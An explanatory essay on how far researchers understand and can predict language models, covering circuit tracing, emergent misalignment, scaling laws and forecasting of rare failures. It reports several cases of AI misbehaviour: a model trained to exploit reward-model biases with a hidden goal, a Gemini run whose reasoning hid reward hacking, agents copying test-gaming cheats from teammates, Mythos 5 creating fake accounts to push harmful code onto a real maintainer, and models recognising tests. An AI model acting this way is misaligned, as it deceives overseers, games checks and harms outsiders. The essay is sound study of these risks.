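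When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation in that conversation and found the same parallel routes as before. They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but it learned to add through many small adjustments that made correct answers more likely, and nothing in that process connects the explanation to the method. A user who asks a chatbot how it reached an answer may therefore get a description of how a person would have done it.

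Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers on a helix, a number line wound into a spring. Distance along the spring gives a number's size, and the angle gives properties such as its last digit. On their account, a model adds by rotating positions on the helix, like the hands of a clock. Ameisen and colleagues consider this compatible with their own findings because both accounts separate rough size from exact remainders, although some of the features Ameisen's team found, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit the helix. Partly different explanations of a skill as simple as addition can therefore both pass experimental tests.

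A complete explanation is possible when a model is tiny and its task is narrow, but nobody has produced one for a commercial chatbot. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add whole numbers and verified its entire method, including rare cases such as long chains of carrying.

### Planned words and a hidden goal

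Circuit tracing has also revealed behavior that people would not guess from a chatbot's training. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

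Although the model outputs one token at a time, its calculation can already include a word that comes much later. This is a better reason to distrust the phrase "just autocomplete" than any test score. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the plan.

A more worrying experiment used a model that another Anthropic team had deliberately trained to misbehave. The team first trained it on fictional documents about biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The team then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit other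 biases described in the documents, which it had not been directly trained to do.

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that was active on text about these biases. It was also active in all 100 ordinary chats they tested, whatever the topic, but for only 1 of the same 100 questions when they removed the chat format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would start an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient mostly through routes that did not involve these features, as if the recommendation had become a separate habit.

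The researchers knew which goal they were looking for, which made it much easier to find. Amodei describes a harder exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to discover it. More than one succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous calculation. Finding nothing wrong with a model is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe.

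### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement of their own method, and they can't say exactly how they would measure such insight. The published examples come from the successful quarter, and even in those, they say they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

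Part of the problem is that the replacement is a rough copy. The largest one for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The error was 11.5% for a smaller research model, but when the researchers ran that replacement by itself, it produced the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. The correction they add for each prompt makes the outputs match but can't be interpreted. When someone asked Claude for malware in scrambled spelling and it refused, almost everything in the diagram for the scrambled words was correction, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

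A copy can also give the right output for the wrong reasons. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change in the copy and the original and comparing the effects. One layer after the change, the effects were fairly similar, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The differences grew with every further layer.

The features also depend on choices the researchers make. Twelve different prompts all led Claude to say "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve, and features became narrower as the replacement got larger. A feature that seems to stand for American cities may also leave out New York and Los Angeles because those have features of their own. This makes it hard to say how much of a model researchers have covered. Amodei suggests that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, of which the 30 million features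 would be a small share, but both numbers depend on how finely researchers divide concepts.

Researchers can also mislabel a feature. Judging only from ordinary text, the researchers had thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could check all 10,000 sums, but there is no complete list of cases to check for a feature that seems to mean "harmful request".

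Older, simpler methods sometimes explain more than circuit tracing. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". Researchers have known for years that small models do this by using attention to find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word that followed it. Circuit tracing holds attention fixed, so its diagram shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this could count as a step backwards. The same gap affects multiple-choice questions. When Claude was asked when the Second World War ended, it picked option B. The diagram showed that it did so because B was marked internally as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

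Outsiders can test circuit tracing themselves. Anthropic released software that produces these diagrams for models with public parameters (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood, which is a good test because the results can be compared with a correct answer.

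### Why some teams turned to practical questions

Training a replacement is expensive. A trained person can usually read a diagram within an hour or two, but checking it takes longer. A developer who only wants to know whether a user is asking for something dangerous may not need a diagram.

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ways of detecting harmful requests, including requests unlike those used to build the detectors. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the model's activations. The team then reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. During the year, it also moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems where it could measure whether a method helped.

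In one of the team's later updates, for example, Google DeepMind researchers investigated which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-related behaviour. They had expected later stages, such as reinforcement learning, to matter more, but most of the behaviour seemed to come from the initial training on text combined with the stage in which the model imitates good responses. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. Still, the finding gives developers a better idea of where to start fixing a safety problem in Gemini, even though the work didn't explain any of the model's circuits.

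In the same year, by contrast, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. The two approaches may suit different problems, because a diagram can show something nobody thought to look for, such as a rhyme chosen in advance, and a probe can't.

### Written reasoning as a second window

Written reasoning is much easier to inspect than 30 million features. Anyone can read it, and a company can use software to scan it for signs of trouble. It is also better evidence than Claude's explanation of its addition, which came after the answer. A model writes its reasoning before the answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer, though whether it does varies from case to case.

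Lindsey and colleagues compared how Claude handled different math problems. In one, it needed the square root of 64. It wrote 8, used that value, and reached the right answer even when the user suggested a different one. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily calculate. It wrote down a value anyway, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation inside the model. When the user suggested an answer to this problem, the model wrote steps that led to it. For example, when the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, the model divided 4 by 5, because the next step was to multiply by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The actual value is about 0.76, with the angle in radians.

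To a reader, the steps looked like an ordinary calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer. The researchers looked inside the model and saw that it had worked backwards from that answer. They confirmed this by suppressing the features for 4 and 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. They had picked the example because they suspected the model would do this, so it doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

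An accident at Google in 2026 showed how training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also acted on the model's reasoning, which Google had not intended. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

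During training, the model used words related to hacking 61% less often, even though signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its hacks that it failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model hacked 100 times at the start, and the signs of hacking track the true number, it would have hacked 126 times at the end. The unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

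A model can avoid a penalty like this by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less, and nothing in the training favours the first. In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The rise in hacking may have had another cause, since training that rewards success also rewards shortcuts that look like success. Google studied one small run that was not part of any product, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

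This result shows, as the cosine example could not, that developers can make a model's written reasoning less faithful while trying to make the model better behaved. Written reasoning is therefore most useful when companies don't use training to shape it, and outsiders can't check whether they have unless companies describe their training.

Even without such a penalty, a model may be able to keep things out of its written reasoning. Cheng cites CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well models can control the content of that reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on it than any model current in October 2026, including newer ones. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. A high score makes a clean-looking chain of reasoning less reassuring, though it doesn't mean that the model hides anything.

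### How much do experts understand?

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, meaning that researchers could now follow the logic behind a model's conclusions. It later told the UK Parliament the same. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later acknowledged it wasn't true, and the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, called it "clearly incorrect".

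Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Albergotti (2025) reports the book's argument that AI companies are building software they don't understand, in a way closer to alchemy than science.

They compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say exactly what every number in it meant. They write that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit they didn't calculate this figure. They also guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Because that range is so wide, it is best read as meaning that the field isn't close.

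Their best example is a successful repair of a common mistake. Many models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, while it made this mistake, and found strong activity associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded at the demonstration, but points out that fixing the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial. The two argue that knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to is different from knowing everything that even one of them means.

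That seems to describe accurately how a language model differs from ordinary software. The comparison with Deep Blue is less helpful for judging whether a system's behaviour is predictable. Deep Blue's engineers understood every part of it, but they couldn't have predicted its next move without running the program. If they could, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. They did know the program's goal and that it could only play chess, but nobody has that assurance about an agent with access to a web browser.

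Amodei agrees with much of this. He says that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words or sometimes makes a mistake, and he calls this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that interpretability can catch up, because each generation of models is more complex than the last. Amodei thinks it could, and would bet on something like a reliable brain scan for models within five to ten years. As the head of an AI company, he has reasons to be hopeful, and he says openly that Anthropic hopes to make money from interpretability. His admission of ignorance is harder to explain as salesmanship. Researchers at rival companies have similar worries, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

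Others think that calling AI models black boxes exaggerates how little we understand them. In a discussion of the essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, one commenter says engineers can readily explain why bridges, planes and the Linux operating system behave as they do, but can't do the same for cultivated plants, most medicines or trained AI models. The commenter agrees that this difference matters, but objects to telling the public that "we have no idea" how AI works, because by that standard we would also have no idea how most medicines work.

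The objection to the term "black box" has some force, because researchers can see and change every number in a model whose parameters they have. They can explain part of how Claude adds, and they have shown by experiment that it sometimes picks a rhyme in advance. It is therefore wrong to say that researchers have no idea how these models work, though that is closer to the truth than saying the question is resolved.

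Doctors prescribe some drugs even though it is unclear how they work, because trials have shown what they do. Tests could similarly substitute for an explanation of how an AI model works, but a company may replace its model within months of testing it, whereas a drug remains the same molecule. Unlike drugs, some models can also detect whether they are being tested.

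## Experiments on predicting what an existing model will do

Ordinary users and specialists both make mistakes when predicting what an existing model will do. This should be easier than predicting a model from 2040, because researchers can run the existing one thousands of times first. The mistakes matter when deciding how much autonomy to give an agent, since anyone who lets one work unsupervised is relying on it to behave in new situations as it did in the ones they watched.

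### Guessing one answer from another

Most people judge a chatbot from a few answers. If it gets a hard physics question right, they trust it with an easy one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference with questions from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects from law to arithmetic. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

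For most randomly picked pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, a small language model could predict the changes fairly well. It predicted that people were more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%).

Such guesses work for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can work out a household's marginal propensity to consume can also do basic arithmetic. Meta's Llama-2 70B model got the economics question right but the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked the players' positions correctly in one soccer puzzle but not in another worded almost identically.

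People can get worse results from a more capable model because they misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic. They may conclude that the second can do any mathematics, use it for single-variable calculus, and end up with more wrong answers.

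The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. The researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for someone willing to use a model at 50% confidence, but lowest, at 0.379, for someone who needed 99% confidence because mistakes had serious consequences. However, the best score at 99% was only 0.392, so the models barely differed, and the scores were calculated using a program trained on the survey in place of actual people. Respondents also saw only one answer before revising their expectations, whereas a regular user sees hundreds.

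### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Specialists know much more about models than those respondents did, but they can also be wrong about how far a behaviour will spread. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment that *Nature* later published. They further trained GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes. The users in the examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it.

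The models then gave harmful answers on subjects that had nothing to do with programming. They wrote that AI should enslave humans, offered dangerous advice and behaved deceptively. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on questions that weren't about code, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers don't intend, and here a narrow bad habit led to misalignment across a wide range of subjects.

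Betley's team also trained comparison models, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the results. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models trained on insecure code that came with a harmless reason, such as a request for teaching material. So insecure code alone did not cause the effect, and the apparent purpose of writing it seems to have mattered.

Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to a statement by the team that Boing Boing (2025) reproduces. Asking beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when almost any result can look obvious. But the researchers rated surprise and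 didn't give probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score from their answers.

An ordinary safety test that checked only refusals might also have missed the change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that these models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving worse answers to open-ended questions about power or society.

Other teams have since produced the effect with different training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three versions of a model trained on narrow material about medicine, finance and sports. The versions answered 168 questions outside those subjects, eight times each, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned.

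The size of the effect is less certain than those decimals suggest. In *Position* (2026), a sceptical paper, researchers trained models on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the models' coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological ones. Another team had reported 4.0% for training on misaligned code. Some of what researchers measure may therefore be a model's general response to odd training data. The rates also depend on which language model grades the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which they changed substantially when a different grader scored the same text. That objection is stronger against the low rates than against rates near 30%.

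There are two main explanations for the spread. The first is that a model learns from its original training text how various characters write, including villains, and training on harmful examples makes it more likely to write like the villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature in GPT-4o that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up could push the model towards misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this explanation in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). When they turned up single features, models that had been behaving normally gave up to 62% misaligned answers. Turning features down brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about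 villains and domination.

The second explanation is that "behave badly" is easier to learn than "write insecure code but otherwise behave well". *Follow the Gradient* describes research in which the broad solution was more stable and fitted the training examples better than the narrow one. Both explanations could be true. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question of which is right as open, because the teams supported their explanations with different models, data and training methods.

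Explanations developed after emergent misalignment surprised researchers are now helping with some predictions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training, and could use it to predict how aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after the training. Researchers who know that the effect exists can thus begin to predict where it will appear, which is easier than foreseeing the effect itself.

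### Agents that see each other's work

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, but developers mostly test them one at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to check whether testing agents individually tells you much about how they behave in teams. Vaid counted each working session of a model as one agent and registered each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

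The agents got programming problems in which one test contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent therefore either reported the fault or submitted code that failed the test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer in order to pass.

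When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions that showed whether the system had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model behind most of the agents. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
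|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task, plus a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A record with only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Someone who had tested this model alone and found the 7% rate would have badly mispredicted how the team would behave. But the agents in the second row also worked alone, and one sentence about how the system accepted work made many of them cheat. In another experiment, the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. So the first test failed as a forecast largely because it left out information that agents would have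 at work, and a team is one common source of such information.

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance label as permission, and that the cheat also shows them how to write code that passes. The second effect would explain why rejected cheats spread too. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system had accepted anything, but once a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

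Results for one model didn't always hold for others. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another team that found the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the Opus 5.5 result can't be assumed to apply to other Claude models.

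Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first programming problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so even a test of a whole network was a poor predictor of how the same kind of network would behave on a different problem.

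All of these experiments used programming tasks with one broken test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. We don't know how often an agent in an ordinary company would come across a cheat. The lesson about testing doesn't depend on that frequency, though, because a 7% rate measured alone was little help in predicting what the same model did with a different file to read.

### What a model says and what it does

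Another way to predict what an agent will do is to ask it. Before deploying it, a manager could describe a situation to the agent and ask whether a certain action would be acceptable. An incident in July 2026 gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reason to test how well this works.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by AI agents at two hacking exercises. Some safety filters were switched off, and the agents had access to the open internet, where they took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into software maintained by a real person unconnected to the exercise, and created fake accounts to press for its approval. Mythos 5 failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

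Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying that the activity was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". A mistake in the setup had left the exercises with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards other methods. The testers had also thought it unnecessary to tell models with alignment training not to trick people. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

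*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's own follow-up, compared the model's statements with its actions. Agents on long tasks write summaries of their work so far, because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers added evidence that the software's maintainer was a real outsider to the summary Mythos 5 had written just before the attack. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation that could harm nobody, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

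After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After sixteen edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section to the summary saying not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. This mismatch between what the models said and did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three Anthropic models but not in the others.

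Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers found that all the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the task continue, and they call this "motivated reasoning". However, they knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have found it easier to spot bad arguments for the wrong answer than for the right one. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to check.

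In the example from the last section, Claude did an addition one way but described doing it the way taught in school. That mismatch was harmless, but here a manager who relied on Mythos 5's answer would have predicted the opposite of what the model did.

To see how widespread the problem was, the researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

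| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason in its written reasoning for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
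| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but they stopped for different reasons, which support different predictions. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because the attack looked too difficult, so an easier attack or a more capable version of the model might go further. Its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did go further. Opus 5.5 stopped because it considered the attack wrong or outside the task, so it should be more likely to keep stopping even if the attack were easier or the model more capable, provided that its written reasoning can be trusted.

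### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5 on these figures, but they were also much more likely to write that the exercise might be a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 did so in 2% of its runs.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it takes the situation for real work, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the measured rate will be

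(0.9 × 0%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 1%

An older model that had the same tendencies but never recognised a test would score 10%. The newer model would look ten times safer, yet it would misbehave just as often in real use if it didn't mistake real work for a test. A model whose training had actually cut its misbehaviour to 1% would get the same test score as the newer model. Someone deciding how much autonomy to allow needs to know which of these two models they have, and can't find out from the score.

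Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and the institute disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Leaving out the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, though it had brought this up itself in only 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate of recognition could be anywhere between the two figures. The runs without any mention may also differ from the others in other ways, such as by being shorter.

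A model can also conclude that its surroundings are fake without concluding that anyone is testing its behaviour. This could bias a test in the other direction, because a model might attack an imaginary person more readily, since that harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting back were fabricated. Its 32% rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people.

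It would be risky to dismiss a model's bad behaviour just because the model says nothing around it is real. Mythos 5 was wrong about its target in July. In four separate incidents that Anthropic has disclosed, its models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings aren't real.

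This doesn't affect tests of ability in the same way, because a model that solves a hard problem during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it detects that it is being tested. UK AISI says that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a significantly harder scientific problem.

### Forecasting rare failures

Some things about an existing model can be forecast well. Apart from benchmark scores, which the next section covers, the best example is the rate of rare failures. Suppose that each request to a chatbot has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer. The chance of seeing at least one in n requests is

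1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of finding one. A service that handles a million requests a day would produce about ten dangerous answers daily on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is over 99.99%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that some real requests are riskier than others. A model picks its words partly by chance, so a request that it refuses today might get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth try. The researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer for every request in a test, even when no harmful answer had appeared. Sometimes they had the model answer the same request many times, but more often they read off the probability it assigned to one particular harmful sentence, which takes much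 less computation.

They then looked at how the riskiest request in a sample gets riskier as the sample grows. In symbols, if p is the failure probability that only one request in n exceeds, then −log p shrinks by about the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten. With invented numbers:

| Requests | Failure probability of the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million | Test |
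| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 1 in 3 | Forecast |

The exponents in the test halve at each step, from 8 to 4 to 2, so the next two should be 1 and 0.5. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test requests once would probably have seen no failures, but could still forecast that 100,000 requests would include one that caused a failure about a third of the time. With real data the factor may not be a half, so the researchers estimated it from the ten riskiest requests in each test.

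They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the probability of failure for the riskiest of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. That margin is generous (a forecast of 1% would count as correct if the truth was 0.1% or 10%), but it is enough to distinguish a failure that will happen daily from one that may never happen. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests.

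Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off, depending on its operator's instructions. Their forecasts missed the true probability by 0.05 on average. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and given the Mythos 5 experiments, an agent might not act on the option it picks in such a question.

The method assumes that test requests are a fair sample of the requests the model will get in use. Developers can approximate this by sampling from past conversations, which should also make a test harder for the model to recognise. But attackers change their methods once they see what fails, and customers find new uses. Agents are even harder to test, because repeating a task that takes hours is far more expensive than repeating a question. A larger sample also doesn't help if the situation changes. Vaid could have tested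 a million agents working alone and got a very precise estimate of about 7%, but it would not have helped predict the team's behaviour.

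## Extending measured trends ten to twenty years ahead

Before training a language model, developers can predict quite accurately how well it will guess the next token. They use a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. Many long-range forecasts of AI extend similar trends in prediction error or test scores. Whether that works over ten or twenty years depends on what the trend measures and on whether its causes continue.

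### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, where researchers trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can know which word will follow "She was born in". The second term is the extra error from the limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra error from limited training text. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

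The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Both models took about the same computing power to train. The team had correctly predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would do better.

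This successful forecast corrected an earlier law. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. Developers who followed the earlier law had been building models too large for their training text.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues also corrected Chinchilla's constants, refitting the formula to get E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) cites their work as support for increasing model size and training text equally. For Chinchilla itself, the new constants give a loss of 1.97, close to the old figure. But E, the lowest loss any model could reach, rises from 1.69 to 1.82, so the two versions' predictions differ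 most for models far larger than any in the data.

Two of the methods in the original paper also give increasingly different results as models grow. For a model with one billion parameters, the recommended amounts of text are 20 billion and 27 billion tokens. For one with 10 trillion parameters, they are 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why by deriving that the best ratio of text to parameters grows in proportion to C^((a−b)/(a+b)), where C is computing power. If a and b are equal, the ratio never changes. If a is 0.34 and b is 0.28, it rises by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in computing power, so the recommendations are far apart after eight or nine such increases.

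### From prediction error to abilities

A lower loss usually goes with a more capable model, but nobody can work out a model's specific abilities from the formula. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.06 lower than Gopher's, yet its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher's. Loss is an imperfect proxy for task performance, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes it, so Hoffmann's team also tested Chinchilla on ordinary tasks.

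One reason for the mismatch is that many tasks require a series of correct steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent of each other.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

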